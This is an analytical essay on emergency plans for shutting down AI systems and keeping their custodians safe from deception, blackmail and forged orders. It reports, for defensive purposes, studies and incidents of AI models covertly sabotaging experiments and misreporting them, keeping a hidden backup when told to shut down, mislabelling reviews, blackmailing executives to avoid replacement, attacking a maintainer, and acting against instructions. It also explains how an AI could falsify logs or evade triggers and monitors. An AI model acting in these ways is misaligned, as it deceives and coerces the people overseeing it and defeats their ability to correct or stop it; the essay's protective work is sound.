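A trigger agreed in advance is a written rule that a particular event calls for a particular measure. A company might decide, for example, that if a system alters its own monitoring records, the engineer on duty will suspend it within 30 minutes. The people who write the rule have time to disagree, and no suspect system is arguing with them. In the emergency, the engineer has to decide only whether the event happened, not whether the service is too valuable to suspend or whether it would be better to wait until morning.

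The federal bill doesn't go this far. Its list of covered incidents sets out when the Secretary may issue an order, but not when one is required.

Nobody can write a trigger for every emergency, and a custodian may treat a missing trigger as a reason to wait. The plan should therefore say that custodians may act without one. An AI that has read the triggers could also stay just short of them. The organisation can keep the exact thresholds out of public documents and off systems the AI can read, although outsiders then can't judge whether the thresholds are sensible. People can also dispute whether a trigger has been met, and an AI that could falsify the records might win that dispute without having to persuade anyone by argument.

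Another safeguard is to forbid direct contact between custodians and the suspect system while a decision is pending. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI has to reach its target, and that the sustained conversations in their experiments are hard to reproduce elsewhere. If a far more capable AI could persuade anyone it spoke to, a ban on contact would matter more than any improvement in how custodians weigh arguments.

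The rule has to cover more than chat, because a model that summarises a custodian's email or drafts the briefing on the emergency is already in contact with the custodian. Custodians would need tools that don't run on that model. At an AI company whose staff use its own model for most of their work, that may mean telephones and paper. The July agent wrote under invented names, so a custodian should also leave any unexpected message about the shutdown unanswered and pass it to someone else to check.

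Cutting off contact with the system may deprive the custodians of useful information, such as which services would fail without it. Engineers who aren't custodians could question the system and report short answers to questions the custodians had set. Some experimental evidence supports keeping the answers short, since the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited the length and speed of its responses. But the AI still moved opinion by roughly ten points, so brevity gives only partial protection. The engineers might also come to believe the system and argue its case themselves.

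Custodians can also record each decision against written criteria, including a decision to wait. A custodian who waits would write down which criterion is in doubt, what evidence would settle it, and when the wait ends, at which point they would have to decide again. Colleagues could then see who chose to wait, and notice if that person had already extended the wait by an hour three times.

Keeping records takes time, which may be short, and an official who expects to see the notes in court may write defensively or call a lawyer first. A one-page form would help. The plan should also let a custodian stop a system first and complete the form afterwards. Even if the record is complete, a bad argument will go unnoticed unless somebody reads it critically.

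That reader should be someone who has not heard the AI's case. Demir filled a similar role by chance, and an emergency plan can assign it deliberately. This reader would receive the evidence and the criteria and give an opinion before hearing the custodian's. Otherwise the custodian might pass on the argument that had persuaded them.

The organisation would need to keep a qualified adviser available day and night, who would be one more person for an AI to target. Consultation also takes time, so a badly written duty to consult could cause the delay it was meant to prevent. The plan could avoid this by requiring a custodian to consult before deciding to wait, but not before ordering a small, reversible measure.

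Neither the persuasion experiments nor the July incident tested these rules on officials. There is better evidence for the reasons behind the rules than for any estimate of how well they would work.

### The risk of false shutdowns

A rigid shutdown trigger can block good arguments against acting as well as bad ones. If faulty monitoring sets it off, engineers may have to stop a harmless system even though they know about the fault. An AI could also try to set off a competing system's trigger to get that system switched off.

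Even if a trigger fires wrongly only once in every 1,000 days that a system operates, a company with 20 systems would suspend one needlessly about every 50 days. Staff might come to assume that every alarm was false, and managers would have a reason to weaken the rule.

If each false alarm suspended one model for two hours, the company would lose about 15 hours of service a year across all 20 systems. That loss may be acceptable for a reversible suspension but not for a harsher measure, so rigid triggers suit only the first step.

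An early suspension also makes hesitation work against the AI. Once the system is off, a custodian who can't decide leaves it off, just as the maintainer's hesitation would have kept the malicious code out of the program. To be turned back on, the AI would have to persuade someone to act.

Organisations can reduce false alarms by using old logs to count how often a proposed trigger would have fired before they adopt it. This works for common faults but is of little use for events that have never occurred. They could also let someone override a trigger when the fault is obvious, but a suspect system would then have someone to persuade again. That person should have had no contact with the system, and should have to name the fault and show evidence of it from a source the system can't alter. Some harmless systems would stay off while that person looked for the evidence.

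## Giving custodians a false picture

A custodian who believes a system is working normally has no reason to stop it. An AI that could create this belief wouldn't need to persuade anyone to wait, because the custodian wouldn't know there was a decision to make.

Safety engineers describe this kind of failure using a control loop. A controller, such as a pilot or a plant operator, sends commands to a system, and sensors send back information about its state. The controller uses that information to build a mental model of the system and acts on the model. If the model is wrong, even a careful controller may do the wrong thing or fail to act. For example, a well-trained plant operator won't open the relief valve if the pressure gauge is stuck at a normal reading.

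*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. In its method, a controller can fail to act when action is needed, act when it isn't, act at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late. For a custodian, failing to act means a blocked shutdown, and acting needlessly means a false one, the same kind of mistake as Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018. A custodian could also order a shutdown after the system has copied itself elsewhere, or lift a suspension too early because the latest test results look fine. An AI that could make the custodian's information wrong, incomplete or late might cause any of these errors without touching the shutdown mechanism.

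Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a human controls a system that contains an AI. They leave out controllers who themselves use AI to understand what is going on. If a company's engineers have its own model read logs and draft reports, the people controlling the model also depend on it for some of their information.

### From the server to the Secretary

The Secretary of Homeland Security would almost certainly rely on a briefing, rather than examine the system, to decide whether a covered incident had occurred. Other people would have compiled that briefing from other sources, and an AI could distort the information at every stage.

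| What people rely on | What it draws on | Where an AI may come in |
|---|---|---|
| Company briefing to officials | Staff summaries | An AI drafts the text or suggests what to leave out |
| Staff summary | Dashboards, alerts and selected records | An AI condenses thousands of records into a page |
| Dashboard or alert | Logs | An AI decides which events look suspicious |
| Logs | The system's activity | The suspect AI writes some entries itself or can alter the files |

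Large developers can't simply remove AI from this chain. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI review of its agents' past behaviour covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No team of people could read that many, so software has to choose which ones they see.

The damage depends on where the error enters. If an AI leaves something out of a briefing, a suspicious official can ask for the underlying records. But if the logs are false, the reports based on them will repeat the error, and an official who checks those reports against the logs will find more support for it.

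### A false report of success

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which an AI misled its own team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a team that planned to train out some of a model's capacity for introspection. Gemini objected that the model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent, but the project leader overruled Gemini and restricted where it could post messages.

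Gemini then secretly altered the experiment so that the planned training change had no effect. The run finished normally, and Gemini reported that it had completed without operational errors but did not mention its own intervention.

Before release, the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved settings, whether the summary had left out any local changes, and whether the person responsible for the release should treat this as the run the team had reviewed. Gemini then admitted what it had done. It later explained that these questions "left me no room to lie by omission." Lynch and colleagues conclude that without the questions, the team would have released the model believing it had undergone the approved training.

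The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its runs and hid the intervention in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, acted covertly once. The other ten models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly, for example by putting the experiment on hold and telling the team. This is still disobedience, but the people in charge know what happened.

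Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. They deliberately searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a model with a low score might still behave badly in a scenario designed around it. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, sorted the runs into categories.

Gemini may also have known that it was in a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation, though it did not do so in the run described above. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These runs are too few to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior. A model that suspects a test might misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching.

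This shows that a current model can produce a convincing report of success while knowing that the report leaves out the most important fact, but not how often a deployed system would deceive its operators. In a separate simulation that more closely resembled a shutdown, an operator asked Gemini to close down its work, and it published a backup of its memory files instead. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it deleted the public copy and kept a secret one. An operator who checked only the public copy would have believed that Gemini had obeyed.

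An AI that reviews another AI's conduct can also give custodians a false picture. Lynch and colleagues gave AI reviewers 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The reviewers only had to say whether the model had complied. When warned that the label "non-compliant" would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its answers. When told instead that the label "compliant" would have that kind of effect, it did so in 16.7%.

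Four models from other developers gave the wrong label between about 1% and 14% of the time under the original warning. Here too, the researchers had chosen material likely to provoke Claude models in particular. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, largely because the model usually declined to give a label. A missing label is much better for a custodian than a wrong one because it is probably more likely to prompt a person to look.

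Lynch and colleagues point out that a research agent might sabotage a run, and the AI reviewing it might keep quiet because it shared the agent's objection. A second AI is therefore a weak check on the first if it has the same values.

### Accepting the machine's answer

People often accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%.

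Expertise helped, but the experts still got most of the misleading cases wrong. They also had the scan itself in front of them, whereas a cabinet secretary who receives a one-page assessment of an AI system often has nothing to compare it with.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. People with this bias miss problems that the machine fails to flag and act on its false alarms. In an emergency plan, missed problems lead to blocked shutdowns, and false alarms lead to unnecessary ones. Telling custodians to be sceptical is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the plan has to give them a source of information other than the machine.

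Long periods without accidents make this worse. Barrett and colleagues note that organisations grow complacent during them, and that controllers' mental models fall out of date as the system changes. A custodian trained on last year's model may underestimate what the current one can hide. Regular audits can catch some of this drift if the auditors look beyond the dashboards that custodians already use.

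### When officials learn too late

Officials can also have a false picture because nobody has told them anything. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the agent found a way around blocks that had kept it out. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

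OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not report the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The company notified the government on 10 September. It attributed the time taken to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

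The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to a public tip-off inbox. Services Australia's security centre ran around the clock, but staff checked this inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

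OpenAI noticed the breach after about eight weeks and told Services Australia about four weeks later. The most senior officials heard more than a week after that. No AI had to deceive them to cause this delay. The agent's break-in was over long before anyone could have stopped it, but an equally long delay during a continuing loss of control would have left every official with shutdown powers believing there was no emergency.

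Reporting deadlines address the four weeks in the middle. A 15-day limit like the federal bill's, counted from 12 August, would have required a report by 27 August, before Altman's meeting. But the agent was in an internal evaluation, so a law with the federal bill's exemption for testing might not have required one.

A deadline doesn't address the first eight weeks, because it starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident. An AI that hid its actions could therefore delay the report without breaking any rule. A short deadline also forces companies to report before they have checked the facts, and officials who receive many mistaken reports may stop reading them closely. Companies could instead send a brief warning within hours and a fuller account later. The law should also specify where the warning goes. If OpenAI had met a 24-hour deadline by writing to the same inbox, the email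 might still have gone unread for a day and a half.

Australia has accepted a recommendation on reporting, but accounts of what it requires differ. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November that companies would have to report rogue behaviour immediately. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date.

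In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the country's rules. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

### Evidence the AI cannot write

If the logs may be false, custodians need evidence from outside the AI's reach. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends keeping records where an agent can't alter them and treating the agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. For example, the computer that receives an agent's request makes its own record of it. Such records help only if someone checks them. The Medicare portal belonged to the Australian government,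 whose systems failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why.

Power use is harder for an AI to fake than a log. If a company says it has shut down a large system but the building still draws as much electricity as before, somebody should ask what is running. But the measurement can't distinguish a permitted job from a forbidden one, and a small copy of a model could go unnoticed in the total. A server drawing 10 kilowatts accounts for one part in 10,000 of a 100-megawatt site. A fall in power use at one site also doesn't rule out a copy running elsewhere. And if the reading reaches the custodian through software that the AI can change, it is no more reliable than a log, so someone would have to read the meter in person or get the figure from the electricity supplier.

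Network traffic gives a better view of whether a system is communicating with the outside world. For example, an alert about unusual traffic exposed the Mythos 5 agent in July. Monitoring equipment can show how much data left and where it went, even if encryption hides the content. But a patient AI could keep its traffic within normal limits, and an AI with administrator access to the network could tamper with the monitoring. The people who run the monitoring equipment should therefore use credentials that the AI has never held.

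A person can also go to the data centre and see whether the machines are off. This is the most direct way to confirm a shutdown, but it is slow, and a large model may run in several buildings in different countries. The inspector needs to know which machines to check, and the inventory is usually another computer file that could be falsified. A printed copy avoids this problem but goes out of date when equipment is moved. Physical inspection is little help in deciding whether a shutdown is needed, because a server running a dangerous model looks like any other.

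### Questions that need a specific answer

The project leader in the Gemini case asked about particular facts rather than whether everything had gone well, so Gemini had to disclose the change, state something false or visibly avoid answering. Custodians can do the same. Instead of asking "Is the system under control?", which invites reassurance, they can ask "Has it used any account outside this list since midnight?", which has an answer that someone can check.

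Engineers who have no shutdown powers should put these questions to the suspect system, so that custodians have no contact with it. The company's managers should answer similar questions in writing, signed by a named person. A written question to OpenAI in late August about unauthorised access to government systems would have made the Medicare breach harder to leave out, whereas a single executive asked in a meeting might honestly not know the answer.

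Direct questions fail if the AI is willing to lie. Lynch and colleagues describe other Gemini runs in which the model lied when asked. In one, it reported invented results and misdirected a reviewer, and the project leader discovered the deception only by comparing the files. Direct questions also depend on someone suspecting the right thing, because an AI can answer them all truthfully if none is about what it has done.

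A confession needs checking as well. After the file comparison exposed it, Gemini reasoned that admitting to being misaligned might set off an investigation large enough to stop the project it opposed. An AI that wanted a false shutdown could do something similar by confessing to more than it had done, or by accusing another system. AI systems can also send false information to authorities directly. The TechRadar article reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia in July and that this went undetected for 72 days. (Forged messages from a custodian's own superiors are a separate danger, with separate safeguards.)

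### A second source before standing down

Most alarms will turn out to be false, so custodians will often hear that an alert was a fault and that they can stand down. A misaligned AI would have a strong reason to give the same explanation for a real alert. The emergency plan can require a second source to confirm the explanation before a custodian accepts it, while still letting the custodian order a small, reversible suspension based on a single source.

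The second source has to get its information by a different route from the first. Two dashboards that read the same log will agree even if the log is wrong, and so will two analysts who rely on the same model's summary. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Before an emergency, someone should trace each source back to its original instrument or record and count sources as independent only if their routes share no step.

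That exercise may show that a company has no independent source for some questions. An electricity meter, for example, cannot reveal whether a model is hiding a capability, and the only evidence may be tests that the model can recognise. Requiring a second source would then keep the system suspended indefinitely, and managers under commercial pressure would look for a way around the rule. An AI trying to keep a rival system switched off could also exploit the rule, since it would only have to spoil one of the two sources. The plan therefore needs to name a person who can decide on incomplete evidence but must state in writing which source is missing before turning the system back on.

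## Blackmail and other pressure

A custodian who knows that a system is dangerous may still hold back if acting would bring harm on them or their family. An AI could use blackmail, threatening to reveal something damaging unless the custodian complies, without having to change the custodian's opinion of the system.

### The 2025 experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models, its own and other developers'. Each model managed the email of a fictional company and could read every message and send its own without approval. From the messages it learned that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and replace it, and that he was having an extramarital affair. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement model took a more global view. In another version, they gave the model no goal, and the emails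 described the replacement as a better performer with the same priorities. Nobody told the models to threaten anyone. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each model tried blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
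| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

Press accounts mostly repeated a few of these figures. Fortune (2025) called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, but seven models scored lower. Llama 4 Maverick scored zero, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

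The middle column is closer to the situation custodians would face, because a misaligned AI's goals already conflict with its operators'. In the right-hand column, some models resorted to blackmail without such a conflict. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the planned replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

An instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

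Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those runs. It called the situation a test 64.8% of the time and attempted blackmail in 6.5% of those runs. The comparison relies on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic cautions may not reflect what drives its behaviour. If it does, a model that behaves well in a test may behave worse towards a real custodian.

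The researchers had closed off most alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to dissuade the executive, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the scenario to make two of the Claude models misbehave more often. An obvious objection is that a model with two options will sometimes take the bad one, and that mentioning an affair next to a shutdown notice practically invites the model to connect them.

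Anthropic concedes both points. It replies that using a single harmful option let it compare the models, and that it was looking for early warnings, not estimating how often blackmail happens in ordinary use. It adds that a more realistic scenario might produce more blackmail, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real. Many models also wrote that the threat was unethical before making it, so they had not simply misunderstood the situation.

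The objection about missing alternatives is weaker for emergency plans than for office software, because a system facing an authorised shutdown really would have few legitimate ways to prevent it. The objection about the convenient affair is just as strong, because a custodian's worst secret will seldom be in the inbox that the AI manages.

### Later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in this evaluation. In a longer technical account with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier behaviour to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models used chat conversations, without tasks in which the model acts through tools such as email. They suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction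 often do. This explanation partly supports the critics of the 2025 scenario, although knowing where the behaviour came from would do little to help someone who received such a threat.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI passed up a similar chance to misbehave. Its average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about why the conduct was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

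The perfect scores do not prove that the models are safe. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They ran their experiments on models whose initial training predated the 2025 study, so those models could not have read about the blackmail scenario. Newer models may have read about it and could recognise it. The perfect scores also cover only Claude, and custodians at other companies would face other models.

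In their summer 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues acknowledge the progress on the original test and describe four other kinds of failure, including the covert sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the four is blackmail, but one simulated case involved compromising information. GPT-5.5, working on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company, found records of a $35,000 payment to his personal account. It passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. It later warned the investors not to rely on his figures, even though he had told it to stop taking actions.

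The GPT-5.5 case shows that a recent model may expose someone on its own judgement, against instructions. The model asked for nothing in return, and many people would think the investors deserved the warning. Some of the 2025 runs also involved no threat. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to the executive's wife while posing as an automated company alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff about the affair to discredit him. A custodian can't prevent exposure by giving in if the AI has already published the information.

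### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. 404 Media reported that the post accused him of "gatekeeping".

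This put pressure on a person whose approval the agent needed, but it was not blackmail, because the agent published first and had no secret it could offer to keep. Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision.

The attempt failed. The maintainers never accepted the code, and after further discussion they concluded that the improvement wasn't worth having. But the post did persuade some people. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his account or the full discussion. A custodian who watched a colleague go through this might hesitate to order the next shutdown.

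Nobody outside the project knows how far the agent acted on its own. Its operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment with very little supervision. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read the post before it went up, but left the agent running for six more days. The agent worked from a text file that described its personality, referred to it as a programming "God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator could not say when some of the lines had appeared.

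Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval. He cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, since the operator's story cannot be verified and the only activity records come from GitHub. He gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that a human was posing as an AI, which has happened elsewhere. 404 Media notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people.

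Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the operator ordered the attack, because personal attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace either way. That is right about the protection a custodian needs, but the difference matters more for predicting what a misaligned AI would do. If the operator ordered the attack, the case provides no evidence about whether an agent would turn on a gatekeeper unprompted.

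### The record of coerced spies

People with access to secrets have faced pressure of this kind for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report from the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Coercion was among the motives of 11 of them, about 5%. It was the only or main motive for five, all of whom had begun spying before 1980. Money was the only or main motive for 102.

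Herbig attributes the decline to the disappearance of the two most common threats. After the Iron Curtain fell, blackmailers could no longer threaten to harm relatives living under communist rule in Eastern Europe, and threats to reveal that someone was gay became less effective as the law and public attitudes changed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported a similar finding from an earlier PERSEREC study.

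In 2008 Herbig told The Washington Times that the 11 espionage cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend, and the later database still contains only two coerced people who began spying after 1989. The researchers worked from public sources and had to judge motives without interviewing anyone, sometimes relying only on the offender's own excuses.

The record also leaves out anyone who gave in and was never caught, and anyone who refused and reported the threat. It therefore shows how many known spies acted under coercion, but not how many threatened people comply, which emergency planners would need to know. Coerced spies also usually have to do more than a coerced custodian would, since they may have to steal documents for years and the custodian might only have to ignore the phone for one evening.

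The data suggest that organisations should worry about more than secrets. Six of the people who began spying before 1980 did so partly to win someone's favour, compared with 22 of those who began after 1989. An AI with access to money could offer to pay a custodian's debts, and a custodian who had grown attached to a familiar AI assistant might help it without being offered anything. Security officers should therefore ask about financial trouble and close attachments as well as embarrassing facts.

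### What blackmail depends on

Blackmail works only if the blackmailer has a secret to expose, the victim believes the threat and can deliver what the blackmailer wants, and the victim tells no one about it. An organisation can prepare for each of these conditions.

A secret is less useful for blackmail once the custodian has disclosed it. A no-penalty disclosure rule lets a custodian tell a security officer about a debt, an affair or an old conviction without losing pay or position. The rule has to cover late disclosures too, because otherwise a custodian who kept quiet when appointed would have that silence to hide as well.

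Telling one security officer a secret doesn't protect someone from blackmail as fully as a change in public attitudes protected gay officials. In Anthropic's first published example, the AI threatened to tell the executive's wife as well as his superiors, and a confidential talk with a security officer would have dealt only with the threat to tell his superiors. The rule may help more by making blackmail easier to report, since someone who has already told the officer about an affair has less reason to hide a threat to reveal it.

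No employer can promise to ignore a serious crime, so the rule must state its limits before anyone relies on it. The officer's notes would also be a collection of blackmail material, so any that the officer needs to keep should be on paper and away from any system an AI can search.

Custodians will find it harder to report blackmail if the blackmailer may be reading their messages. A duress signal is an agreed sign that a custodian can use to show that he or she is acting under threat. It might be an ordinary-sounding phrase in a telephone call, or a second passcode that appears to work normally but alerts the security team. Custodians should learn their signals in person and receive new ones after any use, because an AI that had seen a signal and the response to it might recognise the signal next time. The response has to be discreet for the same reason.

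Under the plan, a duress signal should also pass the decision at once to people who are not under threat, who could order a small, reversible suspension while they investigate. If the signal shut the system down automatically, an AI could get a rival shut down without cause by threatening the rival's custodian. If it only cancelled the custodian's decision, the AI would still get the delay it wanted. Some custodians will forget the signal under stress, and one who has decided to comply won't use it.

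An AI gains little by threatening one person if that person can't give it what it wants without others' agreement. In Anthropic's scenario the executive apparently could, since the model had reason to think winning him over would save it. If any of several custodians can order a suspension and several must agree to lift it, silencing one of them neither prevents the suspension nor ends it. Unlike the custodians' names and duress signals, this rule should be public, because it can deter only an AI that knows about it. Whether it would deter current models is unknown, but rerunning the 2025 scenario with several decision-makers would be an easy way to find out.

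A threat is also less useful once the victim has lost the power to comply. A custodian who reports a threat should therefore hand over to a stand-in immediately, on full pay and with a right to return. The handover should be automatic, so that nobody has to judge the custodian's courage and the custodian doesn't have to ask to step down. An AI might still carry out the threat to frighten the stand-in. It might also use threats to remove its most determined opponents, so it should not be able to predict easily who the stand-in will be.

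### Threats that need no secret

Living honestly doesn't protect people from threats to their families. Foreign intelligence services could use relatives in Eastern Europe to pressure people who may have had nothing to hide, and Herbig considers new forms of coercion by violence conceivable. To carry out such a threat, an AI without a body would need to control equipment or find people willing to act for it. But it could also bluff, and a parent couldn't safely assume the threat was empty.

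There is limited evidence that models would go this far. In an extension that Anthropic calls extremely contrived, the executive was trapped in a room with lethal conditions, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models whose results Anthropic reported cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs when they had a conflicting goal and were due to be replaced.

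The organisation should arrange protection for custodians' families before an emergency and tell custodians exactly what it will do. For example, a security team or the police could go to the family's home while someone else calls each relative on a number kept only on the offline list. The custodian should take no further part in the shutdown decision while this happens. If someone has taken a relative hostage, replacing the custodian protects the shutdown but may not help the hostage. If the organisation hides this from custodians, they will not trust the plan in an emergency.

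Fabricated evidence is another danger for people without secrets. After the matplotlib attack, the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that Shambaugh never wrote. The site admitted that an AI tool had invented them and withdrew the article. Nobody appears to have meant him harm, but the false quotations still appeared in an outlet that many readers trust. A deliberate forgery, such as a record of a bribe, could do much more damage.

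Proving that a record was forged may take days, but a shutdown decision may be needed within the hour. The employer can promise in advance that if an accusation against a custodian appears during an emergency, it will not discipline them until an outside investigator has examined the accusation. This gives an innocent custodian less reason to fear a forgery. It also delays action against a guilty one, which is tolerable if that person has already handed their emergency powers to a stand-in.

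Replacing every accused custodian is also risky. Forgeries are easy to make, and an AI could accuse one custodian after another until nobody qualified remained. The plan could let an accused custodian stay on duty alongside a second person if the accusation is public and the custodian reports no private threat. Several accusations in one evening would be a sign that someone was attacking the emergency plan, though not proof that the suspect system was responsible.

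## Impersonation, forged orders and confirmation by a second channel

A custodian who resists arguments and threats will still follow an order that appears to come from the right person. An AI could therefore try to cause or block a shutdown by posing as an official, or try to obtain shutdown credentials by posing as a custodian.

A forged order to stand down is harder to discover than a forged order to shut down. A shutdown order would go to the company that runs the system. If the company obeyed, it would probably learn of the forgery within hours, because the official named in the order would deny having sent it. An order to stand down would go to someone about to act, such as an engineer who had just seen an alert. The sender might claim that a senior person was already handling the matter. Nothing visible would happen afterwards to reveal the forgery, and the engineer may be relieved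 to receive the order.

An AI could impersonate someone who holds emergency powers and ask for access, for example by posing as a night-shift engineer who has lost a password. The request may go to a help desk whose staff know nothing about the emergency plan. With the engineer's credentials, the AI could shut down a rival system, restart itself after a suspension or lock the real engineer out.

### Impostors in Washington

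By early July 2025, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor. *AI tech used to impersonate Rubio in messages* (Lee, 2025) reports that the impostor used text messages, voicemail and the encrypted messaging app Signal. One official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The State Department thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts, according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*.

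Weeks earlier, senators, governors and business leaders had received messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, which would have given the impostor many influential people's private numbers (Krebs on Security, 2025). Some people heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* reports that some recipients first took the texts for official White House requests, while others thought the texts didn't sound like her.

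Other clues were that the calls did not come from Wiles's number and that the impostor asked questions Wiles could have answered herself, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. An AI that had read an official's email would ask fewer such questions.

The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors had been posing as senior officials since April, and by December it had traced the activity back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes a typical approach, in which the impostor briefly discusses a subject the victim knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. Some impostors then asked for an authentication code that would have given them the victim's contact list, and others asked for an introduction to an associate.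 Either request, if granted, could give the impostor names and numbers of other people to target.

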